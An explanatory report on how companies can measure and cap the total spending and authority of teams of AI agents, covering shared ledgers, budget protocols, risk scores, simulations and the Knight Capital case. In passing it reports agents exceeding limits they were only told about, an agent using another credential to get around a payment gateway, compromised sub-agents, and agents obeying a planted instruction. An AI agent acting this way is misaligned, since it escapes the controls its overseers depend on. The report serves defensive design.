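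The proof shows that overspending is possible but not how likely it is, and it assumes that the agents act without coordination. One solution is a shared ledger, in which the system checks every purchase against a single running balance before allowing it. Another is to give the agents quotas that add up to no more than the budget, such as $25,000 for each sub-agent and nothing for the lead agent. Quotas need no ledger, but they can leave some of the budget unused. A sub-agent with a $25,000 quota can't make a $30,000 purchase even when the whole $50,000 is unspent.

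Heng tested these solutions on a task from TeamBench, a set of tests for teams of agents. Each team could run 20 commands in total. Ordinary teams exceeded the limit in all five runs, issuing between 57 and 72 commands. Showing the agents a live count cut the median from 70 commands to 29, but four of the five teams still went over. When the software kept the count and blocked the 21st command, every team stopped at exactly 20, and average progress on the task did not fall. Quotas of 14 commands for one agent and 6 for another also prevented all violations.

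Five runs per arrangement, on one task and with one model, are too few to estimate how often real teams overspend. They are better evidence that telling agents about a limit is different from enforcing it. A company should probably not lower its estimate of its maximum exposure because its agents' instructions include a budget.

In an earlier version of the experiment, the software guarded a count kept inside the task, but the limit that mattered applied to the commands the team ran. The guard made no difference, and teams ran between 22 and 67 commands against a limit of 20. The $100,000 account limit has the same weakness because it restricts card purchases but not refunds, bank transfers or promises an agent makes by email.

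### Copying a limit or dividing a balance

Many systems for delegating authority prevent permissions from widening as they pass from one agent to another. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) gives the example of a person who lets an agent edit proposals but not budgets. If that agent hands work to another, the second agent may receive the same permission or a narrower one, but not the right to edit budgets.

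Copying a permission like this is harmless in one respect, because two agents that can edit the same proposals can't edit any more of them than one agent could. But copying a spending ceiling can increase the total that agents can spend. If the lead agent has a $50,000 ceiling and passes a $30,000 ceiling to each of two sub-agents, a check that only compares each new ceiling with the lead agent's will approve both. The sub-agents can then spend $60,000 between them, and the lead agent can still spend its own $50,000.

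*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) identifies a gap in AIP, a protocol for agents' identities and permissions. AIP attaches a dollar ceiling to each token, and the ceiling can only fall as authority moves down the chain. But the ceiling isn't a running balance, so other software has to track the agents' combined spending.

Dividing a balance avoids the problem. When the lead agent gives $30,000 to one sub-agent, it has $20,000 left, and it can give the other sub-agent at most that. The table compares the arrangements for the lead agent's group and for the whole account:

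| Arrangement | Sum of the group's limits | Most the group can spend | Maximum exposure of the account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied ceilings, checked separately | $110,000 | $110,000 | $100,000 |
| One shared balance | $110,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| Divided balance | $50,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |

A divided balance is the easiest to measure because the group's limits don't overlap, so they add up to the most it can spend.

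*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) describes a Python library of the same name for building agents. When a parent agent hands work to a child agent, the library takes the child's allowance out of the parent's, so the two can't spend the same allowance twice. A parent with a limit on dollars, tokens or tool calls also can't create a child with no limit on the same thing, because the child would then escape the parent's limit.

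Small mistakes in the code can defeat a sound rule. Version 0.0.3 of Concordat accepted negative allowances. A parent with $50,000 that gave a child −$10,000 would have ended up with:

$50,000 − (−$10,000) = $60,000

The same version also ignored an exhausted dollar budget. Sikaroudi fixed both errors in the next release. Concordat still relies on the application to report dollar spending, so an unreported purchase doesn't reduce the balance. Sikaroudi's experiments tested whether agents wait for a customer's consent, so they provide no evidence on how well the budget splitting works in use.

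### When a refunded payment goes through

Even a correctly divided balance can allow overspending when a payment's outcome is unclear. Suppose the lead agent's group has $50,000, and one sub-agent sends a $30,000 payment but never receives a reply. After a few minutes, the software marks the payment as failed and restores the balance to $50,000. The other agents spend all of it. Then the original payment goes through, bringing the group's total spending to $80,000.

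Waiting longer before the refund doesn't solve this. However long the software waits, a payment that never happened looks the same as one whose confirmation is late. Zhu and Wang therefore keep the money unavailable until there is proof of what happened. They sort every unit of a delegated budget into one of six categories:

- available to spend
- in transit from one agent to another
- reserved for a payment that the system has not yet sent
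- quarantined, because the system may have sent the payment but doesn't know the outcome
- committed to a payment that went through
- forfeited, because nobody could establish the outcome and the company gave up on reusing the money

The conservation equation says that these always add up to the amount originally issued:

available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued

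For the lead agent's $50,000, the position partway through a month might be:

$12,000 + $5,000 + $3,000 + $10,000 + $18,000 + $2,000 = $50,000

When a payment times out, its money stays in quarantine. A signed receipt moves the amount charged to "committed" and releases any remainder. Without a receipt, the money becomes available again only with proof that the payment did not happen and can't happen later. This proof requires the payment gateway to have permanently blocked the old request.

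The books can balance even if a real payment is missing from them, so Zhu and Wang add a second condition, that each payment must match exactly one reservation. Together, the conditions mean that the confirmed payments plus the largest possible amount of every uncertain payment can't exceed the budget. In the example, the group has definitely spent $18,000 and might have spent up to $30,000. A company could report both figures, along with the $20,000 that its agents can still use.

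The method also prevents a less obvious form of double counting. Suppose both sub-agents pass their finished work to a reviewing agent, each with a reference to the lead agent's last $20,000. Software that added the two references would give the reviewer $40,000. Zhu and Wang treat each unit of the budget as a separate item with its own history, so the software can trace both references to the same $20,000.

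Losing contact with the ledger creates a harder problem. For example, a network failure might cut the two sub-agents off from each other and from the ledger when the group has $10,000 left and each wants to spend all of it. If both may spend the balance they last saw, they can spend $20,000 in total, but if neither may, a legitimate purchase has to wait. Zhu and Wang prove that no protocol can let either isolated agent spend the same last unit and also guarantee that only one of them does. The company has to assign the money to one agent in advance or accept that its agents will sometimes stop.

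#### What the tests covered

Zhu and Wang first checked every reachable state of two small models of the protocol and found no violations. One model had two actors and two units of budget, and its 16,592 distinct states included crashes, repeated messages and late payments. The other had 21 states and covered the splitting and rejoining of budgets. A separate JavaScript program also found no violations in the model with two actors.

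They then built a prototype with two processes and real databases, and killed a process nine times at awkward moments, such as between a payment and the reply. All ten test cases stayed within the budget.

The researchers also weakened the rules on purpose to check whether the tests would detect the faults. When they allowed refunds after a timeout, the tests found overspending within a few steps. When they let an agent combine old, overlapping records of a budget, four units became eight. The tests caught both faults, which makes the clean results more convincing because it shows that the tests can fail.

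The tests used scripted events instead of language models and did not involve a real payment provider. The prototype left out moving budgets between databases and rejoining them, so the only evidence for those parts comes from the proofs and the small models.

The proofs depend on several conditions that companies may find hard to meet. Every payment must pass through the gateway, so the guarantee doesn't cover an agent that finds another credential, as the coding agent at PocketOS did. Each payment must also have a known maximum before the gateway approves it, which is difficult for something like a hotel bill that can grow during the stay. Finally, the receipts must be accurate and complete. If the only evidence is the agent's own report, the ledger can balance while the real spending exceeds the budget.

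### Blast radius and authority without a price

None of this arithmetic works directly for write access or customer data, because neither has a dollar limit. Zhu and Wang's budgets can include several quantities, such as dollars and the number of messages an agent may send. But their method doesn't convert one into another, so someone still has to decide how serious it would be to lose a database.

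Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, proposes a score between 0 and 1 for each resource an agent might reach. The default formula gives a weight of 40% to how many people or systems an incident would affect, 40% to how hard it would be to reverse, and 20% to how sensitive the data is. For a production database with ratings of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, the score is:

(0.4 × 0.9) + (0.4 × 0.9) + (0.2 × 0.8) = 0.88

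In Muruaga's examples, a calendar entry scores 0.14, a shared team document 0.40, a customer's personal record 0.72, and sending an external email 0.78.

Each agent also has a risk budget, which its actions use up. An agent's "blast radius" is the set of resources that it has permission to reach and whose scores fit within what remains of its risk budget. Suppose the lead agent has a risk budget of 1.0 and has used 0.1. It has 0.9 left, enough for anything on the list. Under Muruaga's default, a sub-agent's ceiling is 70% of its parent's, and the sub-agent also inherits the 0.1 already used:

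(0.7 × 1.0) − 0.1 = 0.6

The sub-agent can still edit the team document, but it can't reach a customer's record, even if its permissions include one.

Under Muruaga's containment theorem, a sub-agent's blast radius never includes anything outside its parent's. This is because a sub-agent's permissions can only be the same as its parent's or narrower, its ceiling can't be higher, and it starts with at least as much of its risk budget used up. An attacker who takes over a sub-agent can therefore do no more than that sub-agent's position in the chain allows.

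The theorem fails if a sub-agent starts with a fresh budget. Suppose the lead agent has used 0.5 of its 1.0 and the sub-agent's record starts at zero. The sub-agent then has 0.7 left, more than the lead agent's remaining 0.5. The theorem also fails if the company gives the same database a low score for one agent and a high score for another, or if an agent can bypass the software that enforces the limits.

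The guarantee covers only a single chain from parent to child, so it is of limited use for calculating a total. If two sub-agents can each reach only what the lead agent can reach, the same is true of the two together, and a database they share counts once. But the theorem doesn't cap how much of the risk budget they use between them. Two sub-agents with 0.6 left could each take an action that uses 0.4, for a total of 0.8. Preventing that would take a shared ledger, as it does with dollars.

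Totals of these scores are also unreliable. Seven changes to calendar entries would add up to 0.98, more than the 0.88 for a production database, even though few companies would consider those changes worse than losing the database. The scores are better suited to ranking resources or deciding which ones an agent should never reach without approval.

Muruaga's software also blocks forbidden combinations of actions, such as reading a confidential file and then sending an external email. According to a second theorem, agents can't bring about a prohibited outcome if the software checks actions one at a time and the company has forbidden at least one pair of actions that the outcome requires.

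As with segregation-of-duties checks, the method depends on having a complete list. In a test with 544 attempts at data theft, the complete list stopped all of them, but 39.9% succeeded after Muruaga removed one pair. The method can't stop harm that takes only one permitted action, and 60.4% of such attacks in the same set of tests succeeded. It also keeps no record of past actions after a session ends, so an attacker can read a file in one session and send it in the next. Muruaga has not yet had a computer check the proofs.

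### Authority that appears only in combination

Bounded Agents tracks authority through a chain of delegation, but agents can also affect one another without delegating anything. The distributor's reordering agent delegated nothing to the payment agent, yet its edit to a supplier's bank details led the payment agent to send $180,000 to a thief.

*A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* (Parisel, 2026) maps connections like this one. It draws an arrow from one agent to another if the first could influence the second enough to matter, either by writing something the second reads or by communicating with it directly. An agent's "effective autonomy" is every action it can take itself, plus every action of the agents it can reach by following the arrows. This is close to what a record of effective authority should contain.

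Parisel treats direct communication as an arrow in both directions, because a sub-agent's reply can influence its parent. If that influence is large enough to count, each sub-agent in the card example can reach the lead agent and, through it, the other sub-agent. If the agents share a balance, a thief who took over one sub-agent might be able to direct the group's whole $50,000, even though that sub-agent's own limit is $30,000.

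These figures apply to each agent separately and should not be added together. Each of the three agents in the group would have an effective authority of $50,000, and the separate agent would have $40,000. The sum is $190,000, which is even further from the true total of $90,000 than the gross authority was. A company should list effective authority for each agent and calculate the total from the balances.

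The map can also reveal three kinds of authority that no single agent's permissions contain:

- **Authorization composition:** an agent can approve another agent's access and can also influence how that agent uses it.
- **Decision manipulation:** an agent that wants access can influence the agent that approves it.
- **Cross-domain composition:** influence connects areas that the company wants to keep apart, such as financial controls and production systems.

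Parisel illustrates decision manipulation with an invented company. One agent requests a release and writes the evidence for it. Another reads the evidence and decides whether to approve it. A conventional check would pass them because neither agent can both request and approve, but the requester controls the information the other agent uses to decide.

To decide whether an influence is large enough for an arrow, Parisel measures how far apart the two agents' resources are in the company's structure. The requester can write to a sensitive report in finance, and the approver can read a sensitive policy in engineering. The two departments belong to the same division, one level below the top of the company, which gives a base distance of 1/8. Parisel multiplies this by 1.75 because the resources are sensitive:

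1/8 × 1.75 = 0.21875

The fictional company has set its threshold at exactly this value, so the influence counts. The approver also writes decisions that the requester reads, but everything in that direction is inside a single unit of the finance department. The distance is therefore only about 0.014, and the method draws no arrow from the approver back to the requester.

The threshold is the weakest part of the method. If everything the distributor's reordering agent can write and everything its payment agent can read belonged to one finance department, the distance between them would be at most 0.0625. With the same threshold, the map would have no arrow there and would omit the route the thief used. Setting the threshold to zero would include that route, along with every other pair of agents that share a file or exchange messages. A reviewer would have to sort through those connections,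 most of which are probably harmless.

The method also depends on human judgment to record which files each agent can read and write, which approvals unlock which systems, and which parts of the company should stay separate. A missing entry removes a connection from the map. For 40 agents with 300 permissions each, the software would compare at most about 140 million pairs of permissions. That takes a computer little time, but keeping the records correct would take people much longer.

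Parisel also assumes that every arrow lets one agent control another. In practice, an agent that writes a file may be unable to control the agent that reads it, particularly if the second agent uses the file only to look up a postcode. An agent's effective autonomy is therefore an upper limit on what it can bring about through the connections on the map, and a company would need to test the important connections to learn which ones an attacker could use.

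## What simulations and tests show

Separate spending limits can let AI agents overspend together, but arithmetic can't show how often or by how much. *The Irreversibility Budget* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a company with this problem and compares several ways to prevent it. The study came out in August from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems in Germany.

### Fifty purchasing agents and one price alert

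The simulated company has 50 agents, each buying stock for one product line. An agent may spend up to $50,000 per order, and there is also a limit on how often it can order. The company will tolerate up to $250,000 of residual loss (money it can't get back) per trading day.

For most of the day, the agents order rarely and independently. Then an alert about a supplier's rising prices gives them all a reason to buy at the same time. The alert lasts 50 of the day's 1,000 time steps, and each agent is 100 times as likely to propose an order during those steps. At those rates, the 50 agents would propose about 125 orders during the alert and about 24 in the rest of the day.

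The limits allow far more than the company can tolerate. If every agent placed a single order at its limit, the total would be:

50 × $50,000 = $2.5 million

Mohammadi assumes that the company recovers 75% of an order's value on average, so those orders would leave a residual loss of about $625,000.

The proposed solution is a shared ledger that charges every order for its residual loss before the order goes through. Recovery varies from order to order, so the ledger charges a cautious 52% of the purchase price, which is enough to cover the loss on 95% of orders. For a $20,000 order, it reserves:

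$20,000 × 0.52 = $10,400

The average loss on such an order is only $5,000. The ledger rejects any order that would take the total reserved above $250,000. Trusted software sets the charge for each order, so an attacker who takes over an agent can't lower it.

Mohammadi ran the simulation 300 times. When each agent had a separate limit, every order stayed within its agent's limit, but the company exceeded its tolerance in all 300 runs. The residual loss averaged 2.4 times the tolerance, or about $600,000. With the ledger, the company stayed within its tolerance in every run, and the loss averaged about 0.48 times the tolerance.

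The 0.48 follows almost directly from the size of the charge. The ledger is full once the agents have ordered about $481,000 of stock, and the company loses a quarter of that on average:

$250,000 ÷ 0.52 ≈ $481,000

$481,000 × 25% ≈ $120,000

Mohammadi then varied the number of agents. With separate limits, the loss from ten agents stayed within the tolerance, but the loss from 200 agents was 9.7 times the tolerance and the loss from 1,000 was 48 times. With the ledger, the loss stayed at about 0.48 times the tolerance for every number of agents tested.

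The factor of 48 partly reflects a tolerance that stayed at $250,000 while the number of agents grew from 50 to 1,000. Twenty times as many agents produced 20 times the overshoot. A company with 1,000 purchasing agents would probably be larger and able to bear a larger loss. If its tolerance had also grown 20 times, the overshoot would have stayed at about 2.4.

### Stopping after the loss, and refusing before it

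A circuit breaker is a simpler safeguard that stops every agent once losses reach the tolerance. In the simulation, it held the loss to 1.03 times the tolerance when it received loss data immediately. When the data arrived 50 steps late, a delay as long as the whole price alert, the loss reached 2.2 times the tolerance, which is hardly better than with no circuit breaker.

Mohammadi also tested an attack in which several agents work together to move $1.5 million in orders small enough to pass each agent's limit. The limits let all of it through, and the total loss rose to 3.9 times the tolerance. The ledger let through $459,000, no matter how finely the attacker divided the orders.

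The ledger's result depends on recovering most of the stolen money. The attack raised the loss under separate limits from 2.4 to 3.9 times the tolerance. That increase of $375,000 is a quarter of $1.5 million, so the simulation seems to apply the usual 75% recovery to theft as well. If the company recovered none of the $459,000, that loss alone would be 1.8 times its tolerance. A company would need a much higher charge for payments that a thief could keep.

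The ledger's main drawback is that it refuses purchases. It allowed all the routine orders before the alert but only 14% of the orders during it. After the alert, orders had to wait until the company replenished the budget. Doubling the budget let more orders through, but the company then exceeded its tolerance in 33% of runs. The study doesn't put a dollar value on the refused orders, although buying before a price rise could have saved the company money.

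Allowing a human authority to approve up to 50 extra actions per period let 93% of the activity after the alert go ahead, but added $75,000 in exposure. Mohammadi leaves this approved amount out of the overshoot because someone chose to accept it. A company-wide total should include it because the money is still at risk.

In another test, one group of agents misbehaved and used up the shared budget, so a well-behaved group could do only 48% of its work. Capping each group at 60% of the budget raised that figure to 89%.

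### When the ledger has the wrong price

The ledger can only limit the losses that its charges account for. When Mohammadi halved the charge to 26% of the purchase price, the company's losses exceeded its tolerance in 32% of runs. Doubling the budget had almost the same result, because both changes let the agents buy twice as much. When the charge was four times too high, the agents could complete only 5% of their proposed purchases, measured by value. A company would soon notice that its agents had almost stopped buying, but might not notice that its charges were too low until it had lost the money.

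An attacker could also get a lower charge by passing off final payments as refundable ones. In the simulation, this let the attacker move $1.0 million, and the company exceeded its tolerance in 77% of runs. Mohammadi's design is meant to prevent this by having the system itself identify the type of each payment and charge unfamiliar types at the highest plausible rate.

Correlated losses are harder to handle. A price alert could lead every agent to buy the same goods and also make those goods harder to return or resell. If recovery falls from 75% to 25% for all the alert's orders, the ledger still charges 52%, but the average loss is 75%. The company exceeded its tolerance in 59% of these runs, although the ledger showed it within budget.

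Raising the charge during the alert helps only if the system reacts almost at once. With a delay of five steps, the company still exceeded its tolerance in 39% of runs, and a delay of ten steps was no better than not reacting at all.

### What a simulation with chosen numbers can't show

Mohammadi chose the size of the orders, the length of the alert, the recovery rate and the tolerance. Routine orders alone typically used about 85% of the ledger's budget, so a large burst of buying was almost certain to exceed it. The 300 failures in 300 runs therefore don't mean that real companies usually exceed their tolerance, and more runs would only give a more precise average for the same imaginary company.

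The simulated agents also propose orders at random instead of using a language model to decide. Real agents might detect that the warehouse was filling up, or a person might see the first dozen orders and intervene. But a real alert might last longer or affect more than purchasing.

The comparison between safeguards is more useful than the individual figures. A ledger that checks the total before each order can prevent an overshoot that separate limits can't detect and a slow circuit breaker detects too late. This agrees with Heng's proof that agents can't protect a shared budget if each checks only its own spending.

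Mohammadi used 38,452 recorded runs from two public tests of AI agents to check an important assumption, that a shared trigger makes agents act alike. In one test, agents working on different tasks met the same planted instruction, and on average 84% of them took the same external action. This is good evidence that agents respond similarly to the same trigger, but it doesn't show how often agents at one company meet the same trigger.

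Agents have also exceeded budgets outside simulations. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) collects 63 confirmed incidents from 2023 to 2026 in which agents overran a budget for running AI models. The incidents come from public reports on the software site GitHub, so they show that the problem recurs across many tools but not how common it is. They also concern the cost of using the models, not the cost of buying stock.

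Khan also tested what happens when several agents draw on one budget. The agents overspent in all 30 runs when their budget checks didn't wait for one another, and in none with a properly locked counter. The locked counter required no special programming language or new theory, so companies could probably prevent many of these failures with little engineering effort.

Mohammadi's ledger also seems to take little computing time. Reserving and confirming a charge took about 2.6 millionths of a second, but the test ran in one computer's memory with no backup and no crash recovery. A real ledger would also have to handle the lost replies and late payments that Zhu and Wang designed their protocol for.

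### Scoring the permissions a task needs

A ledger works for actions with a price, but many permissions don't have one. In an access review, an organization can at least check whether an agent still needs a permission for its job. Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, asks more narrowly whether the agent needs the permission for its current task. For example, an engineering agent may need access to source code for its job, but not for the task of summarizing a page of the company's internal wiki.

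Noyan used a language model to write 600 requests that employees of an invented software company might make. Separately, a model labelled each request with the permissions it needed from a list of 15, which includes reading a database, running code and sending email outside the company. None of the 15 lets an agent make a payment or change a database, so the trial leaves out the two kinds of authority that matter most in the distributor's case.

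An expert independently labelled 60 of the requests and disagreed with the model about at least one permission in 20 of them. On a second look, the expert attributed half of these disagreements to human error. The labels are therefore reasonably good, but only one person checked them, and that person also settled the disagreements.

Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, then gave each permission a weight from one to three according to its risk. Reading a database counts for three points, exporting a file for two and reading an uploaded file for one. Four permissions have a weight of three, eight have a weight of two and three have a weight of one, so an agent with all 15 scores:

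(4 × 3) + (8 × 2) + (3 × 1) = 31

Noyan trained a small language model on 500 of the requests to predict which permissions each one needed, and tested it on the other 100.

| Permissions the agent receives | Average score per task | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| All 15 | 31 | None |
| Those its department may use | 22.35 | 27.9% |
| Those its department may use and the model predicts | 4.85 | 84.4% |

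The 84.4% reduction also counts permissions that the agent needed and didn't get, so a system that refused every permission would achieve a 100% reduction. The model alone denied a needed permission in 21% of the test tasks, and adding the department limits raised this to 23%. Before the trial, Noyan had set two conditions for real use. Fewer than 10% of tasks could lose a needed permission, and at least 90% of the granted permissions had to be necessary, averaged across permission types. No version of the system met both conditions.

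Noyan also tested rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading a database and sending web requests. Adding them to the model's predictions had no measurable effect. Without the model, the rules reduced three departments' scores by 11.5% to 13.6%, but also blocked 6% to 31% of their legitimate tasks. Most of the blocked tasks needed only one permission from a forbidden pair, but the rules removed that permission because the department was allowed both.

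The trial covers only well-meant requests. An attacker who can change the description of a task might cause the model to grant more authority. Noyan also notes that long tasks can require more authority than first predicted. For example, an agent that starts by reading an error report may later need to inspect the source code and then run it.

In a company-wide measure, the scores would be most useful for showing how many of an agent's permissions its work doesn't require. They are a poor measure of the size of the possible harm, because reading a database counts for three points whether it holds ten customers' records or ten million. Adding up several agents' scores would also double-count any database they share.

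The first of Noyan's papers suggests that grading data by sensitivity would be difficult. The expert and the language model agreed only 60% of the time on whether a task's data was of low, medium or high sensitivity. Any score that includes sensitivity, such as Muruaga's blast-radius score, may therefore depend heavily on who grades the data.

### Asking AI systems what an account can reach

Noyan began with a complete list of permissions, but real companies may first have to work out what their accounts can reach. In a cloud service, an account can get access through its own permissions, a role it can take on, or a rule attached to the data, and no single list combines all three.

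In *Coding Agents Aren't Enough!*, Goldberg, Engelberg and colleagues (2026) tested three AI systems in a company's live account on AWS, Amazon's cloud service. They asked 28 questions, such as which roles could read the company's storage and what an attacker could reach from its most exposed resource. The researchers work for Sola Security, whose product was one of the three systems.

Sola's product builds a map of the account in advance and uses an AI model to query it. The other two systems, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, were coding agents with read-only access that had to investigate the account from scratch for each question, within a step or time limit.

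A language model broke the answers into separate claims, pooled the claims from all three systems and weighted them by their importance for security. The model wasn't shown which system had made which claim. A system's coverage is its share of the pool, counting only the claims that passed a check. The researchers repeated the grading three times, and the systems ranked in the same order each time.

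| Questions | Sola | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 28 | 0.549 | 0.340 | 0.281 |
| Five on access and reach | 0.474 | 0.300 | 0.274 |
| Four on the effects of a break-in | 0.600 | 0.278 | 0.288 |
| Which roles can read the storage? | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Who can decrypt data with the company's keys? | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.11 |

In one answer, Claude Code wrongly reported that none of the account's roughly 5,000 storage containers, which AWS calls buckets, had an access policy of its own. It had sampled only 40 of them. Across the account, 65 buckets had a policy that granted read access to anyone, although other settings may have blocked some of that access. Claude Code did mention the sample of 40, but in a separate field for caveats instead of beside the claim.

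A random sample of 40 would miss all 65 of those buckets about 59% of the time:

(1 − 65/5,000)⁴⁰ ≈ 0.59

The agent's mistake was to generalize from the sample, and a finance director who read only the main answer couldn't notice it. Any report of what agents can reach should state beside each finding how much of the system someone checked. Goldberg and colleagues saw both coding agents generalize this way but didn't measure how often.

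The coverage scores don't show what share of the real permissions each system found. Suppose the three systems together find 100 equally important facts, but the account contains 200. A system that found 55 of them would have a coverage of 0.55, although it missed 145 of the 200. A dangerous permission that all three systems miss doesn't lower any of their scores.

The comparison also has the usual weaknesses of a vendor testing its own product. It isn't clear how much of Sola's lead comes from its map, because the three systems used different AI models and the coding agents had no specialist security tools. The researchers acknowledge that an agent with such tools would be a stronger rival. The test is still useful because it took place in a real account and showed that even the winner had low coverage on some questions that matter for effective authority. Sola scored 0.22 on decryption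 keys, which means its answer missed most of the weighted findings in the pool.

### Turning an agent's actions into expected losses

An insurer needs to know what an agent's mistakes are likely to cost. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) estimates this from a record of the agent's actions and from the value of the data and money it works with.

The method rates how hard each action would be to reverse, from 0 for reading a file to 1 for a permanent deletion. Sending an email rates 0.80 and completing a payment 0.90. The method multiplies this rating by a combination of four others, which cover how much the action could affect, how uncertain the agent is, when the action happens and how clearly the records would tie any harm to the agent. An action that only reads data therefore scores zero, whatever its other ratings.

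In the researchers' example, an agent repairs the way a program handles dates and then updates a live database. Eight of its ten actions score zero. Editing the program scores 0.081 and updating the database scores 0.621, so the average is about 0.070. The formula gives 60% of the weight to the average and 40% to the riskiest action:

(0.6 × 0.070) + (0.4 × 0.621) ≈ 0.29

A further formula converts this into a 22.1% chance of failure. If a failure would cost $29,200, the expected loss is:

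$29,200 × 22.1% ≈ $6,453

The insurance premium would be $12,324 because it also includes a charge for especially bad outcomes. The same calculation could help prevent the loss. The estimated chance of failure is 5.9% just before the database update, which would raise it to 22.6%. A company that required approval above 15% could stop the agent before the update and ask a person to check it.

The researchers compared this method with charging everyone the same price for a given AI product. On 25,000 simulated tasks, the average pricing error fell from about $17,700 to $569. But the simulation strongly favored the method, because it generated the agents' actions from the same hidden chance of failure that determined the correct price. The result shows that the formula can recover a pattern the researchers built into the data, which is much easier than predicting real losses.

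They also applied the method to 1,000 records of coding agents. Reviewing 18.8% of the tasks reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of cases by 72%, to about $3,100. A simpler rule triggered intervention whenever an agent used a dangerous kind of tool. It applied to 25.7% of tasks and left a loss of about $5,000. The recorded actions were real, but the researchers assigned the dollar losses and assumed how much a review would prevent.

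An expert checked 300 of the records and accepted 295 of the suggested labels unchanged, but fully endorsed the explanation for the loss in only 53.7% of cases and partly endorsed it in the rest. The check also couldn't show whether the dollar amounts were right, because there is no history of insurance claims for AI agents to compare them with. The researchers instead used 31 public incidents to gauge the scale of losses, including Knight Capital's trading loss of more than $460 million in 2012.

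The underlying risk score modestly predicts task failure. On 5,000 records of coding agents, it scored 0.637 at distinguishing failed tasks from successful ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The researchers prefer it to a slightly more accurate model because an insurer and a customer can both see why a task received its score.

#### Why more customers don't always reduce the risk

Insurers normally rely on having many customers who don't all suffer losses at once. Xu and colleagues show why this may not work when the customers' agents share a model. Suppose there is a 1% chance each year that a bad update raises the average loss per customer from $1,000 to $50,000. The expected loss per customer is:

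(99% × $1,000) + (1% × $50,000) = $1,490

An insurer that collected $1,490 from each customer would do well in most years, but in a bad year it would be short by more than $48,000 per customer, whether it had 100 customers or a million. A company whose agents all run on one model has the same problem on a smaller scale, so it should report its worst case as well as its average.

### What each method could add to a company-wide figure

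The four methods measure different things, and nobody could sensibly add their results together.

| Method | Result | Possible use |
|---|---|---|
| Mohammadi's shared ledger | Dollars of residual loss | A running total for actions with a known price |
| Noyan's permission scores | Risk points | Finding permissions that agents hold but don't need |
| Goldberg and colleagues' cloud test | Share of pooled findings | Judging how far to trust a list of what agents can reach |
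| Xu and colleagues' loss estimates | Dollars of expected loss | Estimating the usual cost of what agents do |

The two dollar figures, the ledger's reserve and an insurer's estimate, are the easiest to confuse. The ledger reserves $10,400 for a $20,000 order that loses $5,000 on average, because the reserve is meant to keep a bad day within the budget. An insurer's estimate starts from the average loss. It may also cover only what the policy would pay after deductibles, caps and exclusions, so a company should use the loss before those terms apply.

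Expected losses can be added across agents even when they are correlated, as long as each loss is counted only once. Worst-case losses can't simply be added, because they may not happen together. Xu and colleagues price one task by one agent at a time and warn that combining sessions would need a separate calibration.

The distributor's loss of $180,000 to a thief would test all four methods. A thorough investigation of the distributor's systems might have shown that the reordering agent could edit the bank details the payment agent relied on. If the list used in Noyan's approach had included permission to edit supplier records, the approach could have withheld that permission from tasks that only involved ordering stock.

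A ledger would have helped only if it charged enough for payments to a recently changed account. At 52%, the five invoices would have used:

$180,000 × 0.52 = $93,600

That would fit well within a $250,000 budget, even though the distributor might recover nothing. At a charge of 100%, a $100,000 budget would have stopped the third invoice.

Xu and colleagues' method would probably have given the change of bank details a low score, because a database entry that someone can undo rates only 0.20 for irreversibility. The payments would have scored much higher, but they were in the other agent's record, so the distributor would have had to know that the two records belonged together.

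## Cases where individual limits hid the total

Banks, brokers and insurers delegated authority long before AI agents existed. Some lost large sums while every report they reviewed looked acceptable, and official investigations recorded what these firms had been counting.

### Knight Capital's disconnected limit

Knight Capital was a US broker that handled about a tenth of trading in listed US shares. On August 1, 2012, its software traded by mistake for about 45 minutes, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million on the shares involved. The SEC's settlement order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), explains how this happened.

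Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges. In the days before the accident, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers but missed the eighth, which still held a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The function originally stopped once an order was complete, but in 2005 Knight moved the part that counted the shares and never retested the rest. On August 1, new orders activated the old function, which kept trading after those orders were complete.

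The router turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own.

Many of these trades went into an internal account with a limit of $2 million. The limit was "gross", meaning that purchases and sales both counted toward it. By that measure, Knight's unwanted positions came to:

$3.5 billion + $3.15 billion = $6.65 billion

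That is over 3,000 times the account's limit. The limit didn't stop the orders because Knight hadn't connected it to the software that sent them. Senior staff could see the account growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. While trying to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated the old function on those too.

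The SEC thought a simple second check of the installation could have prevented the accident. A working firm-wide limit would have greatly reduced the loss, though it wouldn't have fixed the code. Knight lost about 7% of the value of its unwanted positions, so at the same rate a limit of $100 million would have kept the loss to about $7 million.

### Checking the total before each order

Knight was already breaking the market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010 and brokers had to start following in July 2011. *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011) requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to set limits "in the aggregate" for each customer and for themselves, and to reject any order that would exceed them.

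The rule also requires checks on the price and size of orders, because some mistakes don't change the total. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), which explains the rule, mentions a trader who means to buy 2,000 shares at $2 but enters 2 shares at $2,000, an order that costs the same $4,000.

Some firms wanted to count only completed trades toward the limit. The SEC insisted on counting orders as soon as they go out, because fast software can build up a large exposure before anyone knows which orders have gone through. Suppose a customer has a limit of $1 million, $400,000 of completed trades and $500,000 of orders still waiting. The customer then enters an order for $200,000. Counting only completed trades and the new order gives:

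$400,000 + $200,000 = $600,000

Counting the waiting orders as well gives:

$400,000 + $500,000 + $200,000 = $1.1 million

The broker must reject the order on the second count. Some trading strategies complete only a small share of their orders, so the SEC lets brokers count pending orders at less than their full value if they keep checking that the discount is accurate. A company could count its agents' pending purchases the same way, but the discount wouldn't suit an agent that a thief had taken over.

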